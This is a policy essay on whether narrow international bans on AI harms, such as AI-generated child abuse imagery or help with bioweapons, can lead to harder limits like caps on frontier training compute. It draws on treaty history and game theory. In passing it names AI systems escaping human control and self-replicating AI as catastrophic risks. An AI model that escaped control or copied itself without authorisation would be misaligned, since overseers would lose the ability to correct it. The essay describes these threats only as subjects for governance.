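# Starting international AI agreements from harms that have no legitimate use

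## What the strategy proposes and how to tell whether it worked

Governments have agreed on few binding international rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and the United States and China, which lead in the technology, are rivals over much of what such rules would govern. Some diplomats and researchers therefore propose that states first ban uses of AI that nobody defends, such as producing images of child sexual abuse or helping terrorists make pathogens. States would then build on that agreement toward limits that require powerful states to give something up. Diplomats have tried similar approaches with weapons, crime and pollution, so treaty history offers a way to judge whether this one works.

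No government defends AI tools for producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which includes both photographs and generated images). Offenders take off-the-shelf image models, train them further on abuse imagery or on pictures of one child, and sell the results to other offenders. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a program or service adapted for this purpose, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence did not come into force at Royal Assent and needs a later commencement date. In its factsheet on the Act, the government assures AI developers that the offence does not apply to them, because it targets people who optimise a model specifically to create CSAM.

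The European Union has banned such tools since 2 December 2026, and its ban is broader. INHOPE, an association of reporting hotlines, explains in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that the ban also covers some systems whose providers never intended them to produce CSAM. It applies to these systems if CSAM output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Both laws make exceptions for criminal investigation and authorised testing. Apart from those exceptions, no government claims a lawful civilian, defensive or military purpose for the tools, and in that sense they have no legitimate use.

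Capping the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, would require far more of governments. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want states to negotiate limits on superintelligence directly, and would prohibit any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used in training). DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about four times that amount. Other drafts set looser limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the four strict caps among them range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing beneficial capabilities, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking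 leaks of sensitive information to inspectors.

The states that would have to give up the most are also the ones best able to refuse. McBride and Thierer argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025) that illiberal governments would never keep such an agreement and would use American restraint to catch up. President Trump has voiced a similar worry. In September 2026, he agreed with President Xi on a system for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but expressed reluctance about further safeguards because he wanted the United States to stay ahead (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

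A *first agreement* is an early, narrow international agreement on a prohibition that no government openly opposes. A *harder limit* is a rule that makes at least one capable state give up something it has or wants. Advocates of the strategy believe that reaching a first agreement makes a harder limit more likely.

### What the advocates propose

Judit Bayer, a scholar of media law and international law in Budapest, states the idea plainly in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (2025). Bayer sorts states by two measures, how liberal their governments are and how far they put corporate interests ahead of social well-being. Countries that are similar on one measure often differ on the other. Western Europe and the United States, for example, share a commitment to liberalism but differ over corporate power. A treaty that takes a position on either question therefore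 loses members.

Bayer proposes a "level zero" agreement that leaves out every value some states reject, so it would not mention constitutional rights or human rights. Its only aim would be to prevent a global catastrophe. Bayer compares an AI system that escapes control to an alien invasion, against which governments might set their feuds aside. The treaty would create an organisation, which Bayer calls GAITO, to watch for the development of human-level AI, set basic safety requirements, and respond when a system misbehaves. Its members would be governments and large AI companies. They would commit to transparency and cooperation within this narrow scope but would not have to share resources. Later they could add optional protocols on other technical or social goals, much as the United Nations added new branches.

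Bayer expects states to accept the scheme partly because the danger seems remote, which "reduces the perceived cost of compromising". If she is right, the same states should find compromise harder as the danger comes closer, which is when a stricter limit would have to be negotiated. The danger already looks less remote than it did in July 2025, since by November 2026 Washington and Beijing were preparing a formal dialogue on superintelligence. On enforcement, Bayer notes that international bodies are effective when they control something others need, as ICANN controls the internet's central directory of names. She suggests a central registry for the interfaces through which advanced models connect to other software, with the power to suspend access for those who break the rules. Companies would have to sign contracts to use it, so this option would place a burden on them from the start.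 Bayer leaves open whether GAITO would rely on the registry.

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, works from a longer list of dangers. Its report, launched in Geneva on 6 July 2026, names four extreme risks, which the ICT4Peace Foundation, a co-host of the launch, sets out as follows:

- offensive cyber operations that use advanced AI, including the danger of a catastrophic miscalculation where AI enters the early-warning and command systems for nuclear weapons
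- help with developing biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation on a large scale
- irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous systems

Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks that would leave the rest of AI regulation to each country. Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president, thinks countries can agree to treat models trained with 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP as high-risk, develop common standards for testing them before deployment, and keep a register of dangerous incidents. The group also wants countries that import AI to use their buying power. A state with no frontier developer can still use certification, procurement rules or insurance to set safety conditions for the systems it lets into its market. Countries such as Brazil and South Africa can therefore act without waiting for the United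 States or China.

A compute threshold, a rule tied to the amount of arithmetic in a training run, can serve as a ceiling or as a trigger. Waslekar's band is a trigger, so a developer who crosses it faces closer scrutiny but may continue. Two of the four caps in *How to Catch a GPU* are set at 10^27 FLOP, the top of the same band, and a developer would have to stop there. Agreeing on the trigger might give states a common unit of measurement for a later ceiling, but it would not bring them any closer to accepting one.

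*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article presenting the report and republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes the case for expecting narrow agreements to grow. Its central historical claim is that governments facing a new technology "almost never" begin with comprehensive rules, but start with narrow, practical measures and build from there. It cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance as examples, but gives no dates and does not trace how one step led to the next. Because all three fields now have extensive international arrangements, these examples cannot show how often a narrow beginning stayed narrow.

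Governments may also fear a use of AI without being ready to give it up. The article reports that almost no government dissents on biological and chemical weapons. But it also reports that hostile states already use frontier models to automate cyberattacks, so at least some governments see a use for one of the listed harms. Influence campaigns raise the same difficulty. Of the four risks, helping terrorists seek biological or chemical weapons comes closest to a use that no state would defend.

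Others also hope that narrow rules will lead to broader ones. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for agreed prohibitions, describe such prohibitions as groundwork for broader cooperation. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* goes further, sketching a later protocol that would forbid developing AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures exist. A core group of states could adopt it first, with the aim of applying it everywhere.

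### Starting from catastrophe or from crime

Bayer and the Strategic Foresight Group both start from catastrophe, while child-protection groups and criminal-justice bodies start from crimes happening now. The day after the Strategic Foresight Group's launch, in the same city, governments, UN agencies and technology companies formed a coalition on children's rights and AI. Global Issues' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) reports that their common ground was the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which more states have ratified than any other treaty on human rights. Bayer would keep human rights out of the text to attract more states, but this convention's wide membership shows that a human rights treaty can attract them too.

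Starting with crime is also a shorter route to agreement, because much of the law already exists. In June 2026 the committees that oversee two European conventions, one on cybercrime and one on the sexual abuse of children, declared that the criminal provisions of both apply whatever technology an offender uses. But according to the Council of Europe's *Creating, altering and distributing AI-generated child sexual abuse material is criminalised* (2026), the committees also encouraged member states to review reservations that may limit prosecution of AI-generated material. A reservation excludes or changes part of a treaty for the state that makes it. Governments that all condemn the abuse of children can still disagree about whether a wholly synthetic image is a crime.

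The two starting points could lead to different next steps. Under a treaty on CSAM, police forces would define offences alike, share evidence and remove material. States that have learned to do this are better placed to pursue other crimes, such as fraud or extortion with generated images, but the work does not require them to restrain their own laboratories. An agreement on catastrophic risk would cover model testing and incident reports from the start, and these are closer to what a cap on training would need. Baker (2024) argues in *International law and advanced AI* that rules about harmful uses are simple and can do a good deal to curb deliberate misuse, but do not address a system that malfunctions or escapes control while someone is using it for a permitted purpose. For that, Baker looks to controls on how developers build AI or on the supply of chips.

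The European rule on CSAM holds providers responsible for foreseeable outputs. With it, EU lawmakers moved from punishing offenders to placing duties on companies that build general-purpose tools. A rule about crime can therefore reach developers, but this one requires safeguards against one kind of output, which is still far from limiting how powerful a model may be.

### How an agreement comes to bind

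A treaty goes through several stages before it binds any state. The negotiating states first adopt it, which DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines as settling its form and content by a formal act such as a vote. Then they sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet commit a state to its terms, but it does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A state later consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, often after its parliament has approved. The treaty enters into force once it meets the condition in its text, commonly a certain number of ratifications, and then binds the states that have consented. A government can therefore vote for a treaty and sign it but not be bound by it for decades.

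Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right.

A political statement skips all these stages. Governments announce what they intend, and the announcement creates no legal duty. The IWF's *Global leaders and AI developers can act now to prioritise child safety* describes one such statement, which affirmed that AI must be developed in a way that protects children from sexual abuse. Its 27 signatories included the American and Australian governments, TikTok and Snap. In another example, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in a television interview an understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions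 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Unless the two governments turn that understanding into a treaty, either could abandon it without breaking international law.

The legal difference between a treaty and a political statement may matter less in practice than it seems. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute among NATO members and China, and assumes that no party can technically shut down another's data centres. The great powers would then comply even with a signed treaty mainly to protect their reputations. A political statement also relies on reputation, but it usually leaves more room to dispute what each party promised.

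### A test for progress

Claims that a modest agreement "led to" a stronger one are common in this field and seldom come with evidence. Five facts about each historical case make them easier to check:

1. The first agreement, with what it prohibited.
2. The next harder limit, if there was one. A later text that restates the first in firmer language does not count, and neither does one that only adds members who had nothing to give up.
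3. The years between the two.
4. Whether the states with most to lose joined. For a treaty this means ratifying it. For a cap on frontier training, the states in question would be the United States and China.
5. The evidence that the first step caused the second, instead of merely preceding it.

The number of years matters for judging recent agreements fairly. Baker points out that the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took more than ten years to negotiate, counting from the first UN discussions on supervising nuclear material. By that standard, an AI agreement from 2025 or 2026 that has led to nothing further has not yet failed. But AI is changing much faster than treaties usually do, and a second step taken after ten years may regulate a technology nobody uses any more.

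Causation is the hardest of the five to establish. Baker writes that a 1990 accord between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included a pledge to work toward a global ban on chemical weapons, "eventually led to" the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The accord did come first, but diplomats in Geneva had been negotiating a worldwide ban since the 1980s, so the convention might have followed without it. Showing that the accord mattered would require evidence of its influence, such as a government that changed its position because of it or a provision that negotiators carried over into the convention. In other cases, the first agreement may have contributed to a later one by setting a date for further talks, or by creating a body whose inspectors or scientists later made a stricter rule workable.

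Such evidence has to be weighed against other explanations. A war or a disaster may have frightened governments into acting. A new product may have made the old one easy to give up, or a military may have lost interest in a weapon for unrelated reasons. In each case, states could have agreed to the harder limit at about the same time without a first agreement. Cases where states reached a first agreement and then stopped are just as informative, because they show how often the strategy fails even when conditions looked promising at the start.

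## Why an easy agreement may or may not lead to a harder one

A first agreement could make a harder limit more or less likely. It could help in several ways, most of which would leave evidence, such as an inspectorate taking on new duties or a ministry lobbying for stricter rules. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about how cooperation between states deepens, mainly using evidence from treaties on trade, arms and pollution.

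### How a first agreement could help

An agreement often creates an organisation that prepares meetings of its members and has experts read the reports governments submit. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010) distinguishes two ways of checking on states, using terms from studies of the US Congress. In a "police patrol", a central body routinely looks for violations, as the IAEA's inspectors do under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a "fire alarm", private parties complain when they notice a breach, as foreign investors can under many investment treaties. Such systems can grow. Reviews under wildlife agreements became more elaborate and effective over the years, and by 1998 four of the 19 wildlife agreements concluded since 1970 provided for on-site inspection.

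An existing body with trained staff saves the negotiators of a harder limit some time and money, provided the staff's skills apply to the new task. People who run a hotline for abuse images know how to classify photographs and trace uploads, but that does not prepare them to count chips in a data centre.

Governments also learn from an agreement how the others behave. Robert Keohane, a theorist of international institutions, compared treaty-making to the market for used cars, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones stay away. But keeping a promise reveals less about a state that had little reason to break it. A government with no use for AI-made abuse images will keep a ban on them whether or not it is trustworthy. Its rivals learn that it can police its own territory and file reports on time, but they learn very little about whether it would stop a profitable training run.

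Stigma might also help an easy agreement lead to a harder one. Once governments treat an act as shameful, they may stop weighing its advantages and disadvantages. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, mentions a milder version, in which states sign a treaty without the great powers and hope that it will put pressure on those who stayed out. But a harm that nobody defends already carries stigma. To affect a state with something to lose, the stigma would have to spread to a related activity, such as from making abuse images to releasing image models without safeguards.

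The last link between an easy agreement and a harder one is domestic politics. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, describes implementation as passing laws, issuing regulations and setting up institutions. Officials who run such institutions gain budgets and expertise, and often a professional interest in closing gaps in the rules. Companies that have paid for safeguards may want their foreign competitors to have to pay for them too.

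Some scholars, whom Downs calls transformationalists, go further and think that taking part in an agreement changes what governments want. They would admit nearly every state, keep the initial obligations soft, require near-unanimity for decisions and avoid penalties. They expect that years of discussion and shared information will make members willing to accept stricter rules. Bayer's "level zero" agreement follows much the same plan.

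### How it could get in the way

Governments often negotiate because voters or campaigners demand action. Signing a treaty satisfies that demand, even if the treaty changes little. Many scholars cited a Mediterranean anti-pollution plan as an example of experts helping governments to cooperate. But according to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), governments reached consensus on the plan by removing every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution then increased. It is harder to establish whether the plan's reputation delayed a better agreement.

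A list of prohibited acts can also be read as allowing everything else. Raustiala notes that international commitments can legitimise what states already want to do. For most of their history, the international whaling agreements set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Whalers could say they were staying within an international limit, and compliance was nearly perfect on paper, although later evidence suggests that the Soviet Union falsified its figures. A government whose laboratories use AI to study pathogens could likewise cite a treaty that bans only terrorists' use and call its own programme lawful. Drafters can reduce this risk with a clause stating that the treaty does not imply approval of anything it leaves out.

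Starting with an easy agreement may also delay a harder one. Downs criticises transformationalists for ignoring what states could have achieved instead of waiting for everyone. He imagines France and Germany putting off the European Community to join Britain in a weak agreement that it found unthreatening, and asks how long it would have taken to persuade the British to integrate. He adds that many long negotiations, including those between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, changed little. Delay is a bigger problem with AI, because the technology that a harder limit would govern keeps changing during the talks.

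### Why good compliance proves little

States keep most of their treaties, even though few provide for penalties. In the early 1990s Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes saw this as a reason for optimism about international cooperation, since governments that keep their word without threats could presumably keep stricter treaties too. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom agree that states mostly comply but reject that inference, and they use a story about school orchestras to explain why.

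Counting an orchestra's mistakes does not show whether rehearsals help unless the count also allows for the difficulty of the music, because orchestras choose what they play. For example, a school board member who wants to show that spending on music is wasteful attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where budget cuts have reduced rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. She finds few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals do not improve an orchestra. But the orchestras with little time to rehearse may have avoided mistakes by playing Haydn instead of Mahler.

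Governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect members to break, so most existing treaties are ones that states find easy to keep. The treaties available to study therefore include few hard cases, which statisticians call a selection effect.

Correcting for it requires a measure of how difficult each treaty is. Downs and colleagues use *depth*, the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or from the trend in the years before. Either estimate can be wrong. As Raustiala points out, economic collapse brought the former Soviet states into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties, because pollution fell along with output.

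Their model of a tariff treaty shows why depth matters. Two countries each tax the other's goods at 100 per cent. Both would be better off if both cut their tariffs, but each would do better still by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. This is a *prisoners' dilemma*, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating.

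Because the countries trade year after year, each can punish the other for cheating by raising its own tariffs again for a time. The threat works if the cheat would lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating. The punishment does not have to be fair or match the harm done to the victim. The threat's effect also depends on how heavily a country weighs future losses. Economists express this weight as a discount factor, δ, which is the present value of a benefit worth 1 in the next period. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, equivalent to an interest rate of about 5 per cent.

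On these assumptions, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to support a 5 per cent cut in tariffs. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened punishment must last longer. Even the threat of endless punishment cannot support a cut deeper than 37.19 per cent. Two countries could therefore keep a 5 per cent treaty perfectly for decades and still be unable to sustain a cut of 40 per cent.

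The exact limit depends on the assumptions, including that the only punishment is a return to high tariffs. In his 1998 article, Downs lists other penalties that states use, such as withholding a promised loan or technology transfer, or excluding the offender from unrelated agreements. Adding such a penalty would raise the limit.

### A worked illustration

*Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) recounts that political scientists have long described arms levels as a prisoners' dilemma too, so similar reasoning may apply to limits on weapons or AI. The following numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates about AI.

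Suppose that two rivals could restrict some activity completely, and let *d* be the share of that restriction they agree to, from 0 to 1. Each of them gains *d* in every period in which both comply. A party that cheats makes a one-time gain of 50*d*², after which the other notices and abandons the agreement for good. The cheat then loses *d*δ in the next period, *d*δ² in the one after, and so on, which adds up to *d*δ/(1−δ). Cooperation holds if

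50*d*² ≤ *d*δ/(1−δ), which simplifies to *d* ≤ δ/(50(1−δ)).

Lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.8 reduces the maximum *d* from 0.38 to 0.08. A race could lower δ because governments that expect the next two years to settle who leads will give little weight to benefits after that.

| Share of the restriction agreed (*d*) | Gain from cheating | Loss from cheating, δ = 0.95 | Loss from cheating, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
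| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 4.50 | 5.70 | 1.20 |

Both sides comply with the small agreement (*d* = 0.05) whether or not they are racing, but they comply with the larger one (*d* = 0.3) only if they are not racing. An observer who sees perfect compliance with the small agreement therefore cannot tell whether they are racing, or whether the larger agreement would hold.

In the model, a first agreement helps sustain a deeper one if it speeds up detection, makes cheating less attractive, adds a penalty or gives governments reason to care more about the future. With δ at 0.95, the largest sustainable *d* falls from 0.38 to about 0.19 if a government can cheat unnoticed for two periods instead of one and makes the same gain in each. Inspectors who shorten the delay can therefore make a deeper limit possible, if they can watch the activity that the deeper limit covers. Stigma that halved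 the gain from cheating would double the limit from 0.38 to 0.76. But the habit of complying at 0.05 does not by itself change any term in the formula.

### What happened with arms, trade and pollution

Downs and colleagues find that the early nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were shallow. The interim agreement of 1972, from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. The United States was building none, and the Soviet Union could finish those under construction. Both countries could add submarine-launched missiles. SALT II, signed in 1979, required real reductions in launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

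Much deeper treaties followed between 1987 and 1991. One eliminated intermediate-range missiles, another sharply reduced conventional forces in Europe, and START, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent. This looks like the sequence that advocates of first agreements hope for. Downs and colleagues doubt that even these treaties were as deep as they seem, because their depth is measured against a Soviet political system that was disappearing. They liken this to judging NATO's achievement by how differently Germany behaved during and after the Second World War. The same upheaval makes it hard to credit SALT with the later treaties. It explains the 1987 missile treaty less well, because the Soviet Union lasted another four years, although its policies had already begun to change.

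The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, was deep and weakly enforced. It allowed countries to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged them from responding to those they knew about or suspected.

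Downs and two colleagues examined fifty multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions beyond non-binding arbitration, and five had language too vague to classify. The other ten provided for specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. The researchers scored each agreement for strength of enforcement and for depth, which they judged from published accounts of how far behaviour had changed since signing. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

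That is a strong association, though Downs calls the depth measure "admittedly crude". The association also has several possible explanations. States may insist on penalties before they accept a demanding treaty, the penalties may have changed behaviour, or the governments that care most about a problem may choose both strict terms and penalties. Whichever is true, the figure gives little support to the hope that agreements will deepen while enforcement stays weak.

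World trade rules also combined deeper commitments with stronger enforcement. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could veto the panel's ruling, and the members authorised sanctions only once. When governments negotiated deeper commitments and created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, they made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues believe that states would not have accepted the deeper commitments without this stronger enforcement.

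A weak agreement on oil tankers eventually led to an effective one. From 1954, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, with little success. In 1978 they switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, so that crews no longer filled oily cargo tanks with seawater and pumped it out again. Ronald Mitchell, who studied the change, found almost perfect compliance with the new rule, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The same international maritime body oversaw both sets of rules, so the early agreement may have helped by keeping that body working on the problem. But the switch took 24 years, and compliance improved only when governments regulated something inspectors could see in port and backed it with a serious penalty.

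### Management or enforcement

Chayes and Chayes instead trace most violations to vague treaty language, to governments that lack the means to carry out their promises, and to social and economic changes that governments do not control. Punishment fixes none of these problems. It falls mainly on weak states, because only major powers can impose sanctions on their own, and it may start a cycle of retaliation over a minor breach. Chayes and Chayes recommend better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and above all transparency. A government has less to gain from cheating if it expects others to find out, even if it does not expect sanctions.

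In his 1998 article, Downs replies that governments partly choose to be vague or incapable. Negotiators often write an ambiguous clause because they could not agree on a clear one, and a state can later use the ambiguity as cover. Politicians who say they lack capacity tend to increase it after a scandal. He also argues that the rarity of punishment does not prove that threats are irrelevant, since a threat that works seldom has to be carried out. But punishment would be just as rare if threats were irrelevant, so its rarity does not support either view.

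The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of treaty in mind. Some agreements solve a *coordination game*, in which no party gains by breaking the rules once everyone has settled on them. Downs's examples include procedures for bank transfers, emergencies at sea and notifying others of nuclear accidents. The warning system for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on is close to this type, although a government might still prefer to hide an embarrassing accident. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that their argument "fizzles" if prisoners' dilemmas are rare in the areas that matter.

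For governments, a ban on tools for producing CSAM also resembles a coordination game. None of them wants to make the tools, and failures will mostly come from differing definitions or police who lack the necessary skills. Advice and assistance suit those problems well. A cap on frontier training is much closer to a prisoners' dilemma. Chayes and Chayes may therefore be right about the first agreement, and Downs about the cap. A first agreement designed entirely around assistance could work and still leave governments without the penalties that a training cap would need.

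### Starting with a few committed states

States could start with a demanding rule for a few members instead of an easy rule for everyone. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the case for this in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). The committed states agree first, and others join as they become willing to accept the standard. Gilligan illustrates the reasoning in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) with eleven states that vote on a single pollution limit for all members. The states are ranked from strictest to most lenient by how much pollution each would like to allow. If all eleven join, the sixth state's preferred limit wins a majority. If only the five strictest join, the third state's limit wins, and the agreement is considerably deeper.

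The environmental treaties give this some support. Among the fifty agreements, Downs and his colleagues identified fourteen that followed the transformationalist plan and seven that began with a limited membership and much stronger enforcement. On their rough scale, the median agreement among the seven was 53 per cent deeper than the median among the fourteen, a difference that remained significant when they allowed for the number of members. Nearly a third of the soft, inclusive agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The stricter ones also grew, expanding their membership by an average of 308 per cent. These figures are suggestive at best, because the comparison covers only 21 agreements and states chose which kind to join.

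Downs sets the condition that the founding members must gain something substantial from cooperating on their own. He warns that a security agreement without the reluctant states may accomplish almost nothing. This matters for AI because a cap on frontier training that left out the United States and China would miss most of the developers it needed to restrain.

Gilligan argues that a treaty must trade depth for wide membership only when every member has to accept the same limit. In his model, states can negotiate individual limits, so a reluctant state can join with a modest obligation without weakening anyone else's. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for instance, gave its members different emission limits. Different limits suit quantities better than outright bans, such as a ban on abuse images, for which nobody would propose national allowances. But a first agreement hardly needs them,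 because no government openly opposes the ban. Agreement is more difficult on a harder limit, such as one on training compute. States could in principle accept different ceilings, but a state with a lower one might be agreeing to stay behind the others.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, also consider a simple choice between depth and participation misleading, because depth has several dimensions, including how specific a treaty's obligations are. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off exists when a large group of states makes its initial trade agreement, because the members want different things. They expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. If the same were true of AI, a broad first agreement would reduce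 later depth less than the 1998 argument implies. However, trade partners can usually deny the benefits to a state that cheats, which is much harder when the benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe for everyone.

### What each theory predicts

All of these theories are compatible with good compliance under an easy treaty, so good compliance doesn't show which theory is right. The results of states' attempts to go further are more informative.

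If taking part changes what governments want, broad and soft agreements should become stricter without losing their reluctant members. Records of the talks should also show governments changing their positions because of what they heard there, before a crisis or a cheaper alternative gave them another reason. If the 1998 argument for starting small is right, the deepest agreements should mostly have begun with a few committed states, with later members accepting rules that were already strict.

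The enforcement theory predicts many shallow agreements with almost perfect compliance. Harder limits should have come with better detection or stronger penalties, and states should have deliberately violated deep agreements that lacked these, as they did the Washington Naval Treaty. Chayes and Chayes would expect demanding treaties to hold without strong penalties, as long as their members received help and clear information. They would expect violations to be most common where the rules are vague or the governments are poor.

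All of these may matter less than events outside the negotiations. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. If so, harder limits would follow soon after such changes, as when chemical companies found substitutes for gases that damage the ozone layer. They would come at about the same time with or without a first agreement.

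If a first agreement makes later ones harder to reach, we would expect public attention to fall after the signing, and the governments that would lose most from further limits to cite the existing treaty as a reason to refuse them.

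## Choosing the first harm to prohibit

The choice of which harm to prohibit first partly determines how much the agreement can contribute to a harder limit. A negotiator can learn more by breaking "no legitimate use" into five questions than by relying on revulsion, which is a poor guide to the choice.

### Five questions about a candidate

The first question is whether any government claims a lawful, defensive or research use for a candidate for prohibition. Governments' actions are better evidence of this than the statements they endorse. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* points out that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The recommendation is not binding, and many of those governments run large surveillance programmes that they defend as policing or counter-terrorism.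 An exemption for named bodies can satisfy police and safety testers who claim a use, but a claim from whole industries or armed forces rules the candidate out, because exempting them would leave little to prohibit.

Negotiators also need to know whether inspectors could tell banned tools from permitted ones. A model trained on abuse images and advertised to offenders is easy to recognise. A ban on a dual-use tool, which has both permitted and prohibited uses, has to depend on what the user intends or which safeguards the maker has built in.

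Who enforces a ban depends on who is likely to violate it. Each government can police criminals on its own territory, and a treaty mainly helps police forces cooperate across borders. But governments do not prosecute themselves, so if they are the likely violators, the parties need some way to check on one another.

If the harm is already illegal everywhere, a new agreement adds little beyond shared definitions and cooperation. Negotiators have to check the legality of each act separately, because a country may outlaw an image but not the software that produced it.

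The last question is whether the ban would require measures that harder limits also need, such as testing models before release, reporting incidents and giving outsiders access to a developer's records. The answer shows whether agreeing to the ban would prepare states for further limits, whereas the other questions mostly concern how easily they could agree.

| Candidate | Does a government claim a use? | Can inspectors tell it apart? | Likely violators | Illegal everywhere? | Shared with harder limits |
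|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated CSAM and tools built for it | Only for police work and testing | Yes for tools built for it, no for general image models | Criminals | No: laws differ on synthetic images and on tools | Little, unless the ban covers general models |
| Tools that undress people in photographs | Not without consent | Partly, because consent is invisible in an image | Individuals and app makers | No | Little, unless the ban covers general models |
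| AI help with biological or chemical weapons | Not for weapons, but widely for medicine and defence | With difficulty | Terrorists, possibly secret state programmes | The weapons nearly everywhere, AI help seldom by name | Capability tests, access controls, incident reports |
| AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | Not openly, though militaries want AI for warning and advice | Hardly, because the systems are secret | Nuclear-armed governments | No | Trust between rivals, but no checks on training |
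| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Yes, for security and policing | Only after states agree on definitions | Governments | No | Little |
| Self-replicating AI | Not if uncontrolled, but developers want AI that improves AI | No natural threshold | Developers | No | Capability tests and limits on development |

AI help with biological or chemical weapons is widely condemned, and prohibiting it would require some of the same work as harder limits. Almost every state has joined the treaties that ban the weapons themselves. To stop a model from helping terrorists, a developer has to test what the model can explain and restrict who receives the answers, and frontier developers would need the same kind of testing under a stricter regime. Prohibiting such help is difficult because an explanation of how a virus evades the immune system is also useful to a vaccine designer. For chemistry, the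 Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began a list of possible misuses of AI in a report of March 2026, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

Governments would give up little by banning AI from launching nuclear weapons if none of them plans to allow it, and the United States and China have already agreed on the principle. But outsiders cannot inspect the command systems. Software that only recommends a launch might also determine the outcome in practice, if an officer has only a few minutes to accept or reject the recommendation.

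Surveillance fails on the first question even in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than most. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, the list of practices it forbids outright, has applied since February 2025. It originally named eight:

- manipulating people by deceptive or subliminal techniques
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability
- social scoring
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling
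- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build databases
- inferring emotions at work or in schools
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions
- real-time facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places

The EU AI Act's ban on police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places has exceptions for finding missing people, preventing imminent threats to life and locating suspects in serious crimes. The Act also does not cover military and national security uses. If EU members insisted on these exceptions among themselves, a worldwide ban on mass surveillance would need at least as many.

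Unlike a ban on CSAM, a ban on self-replicating AI would require nearly everything that a harder limit needs, but few governments are ready for it. The Global Call's example would prohibit systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A company could comply by authorising the copying or improvement itself, so the rule would restrain little unless someone outside the company could refuse authorisation.

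### How much abuse material AI produces

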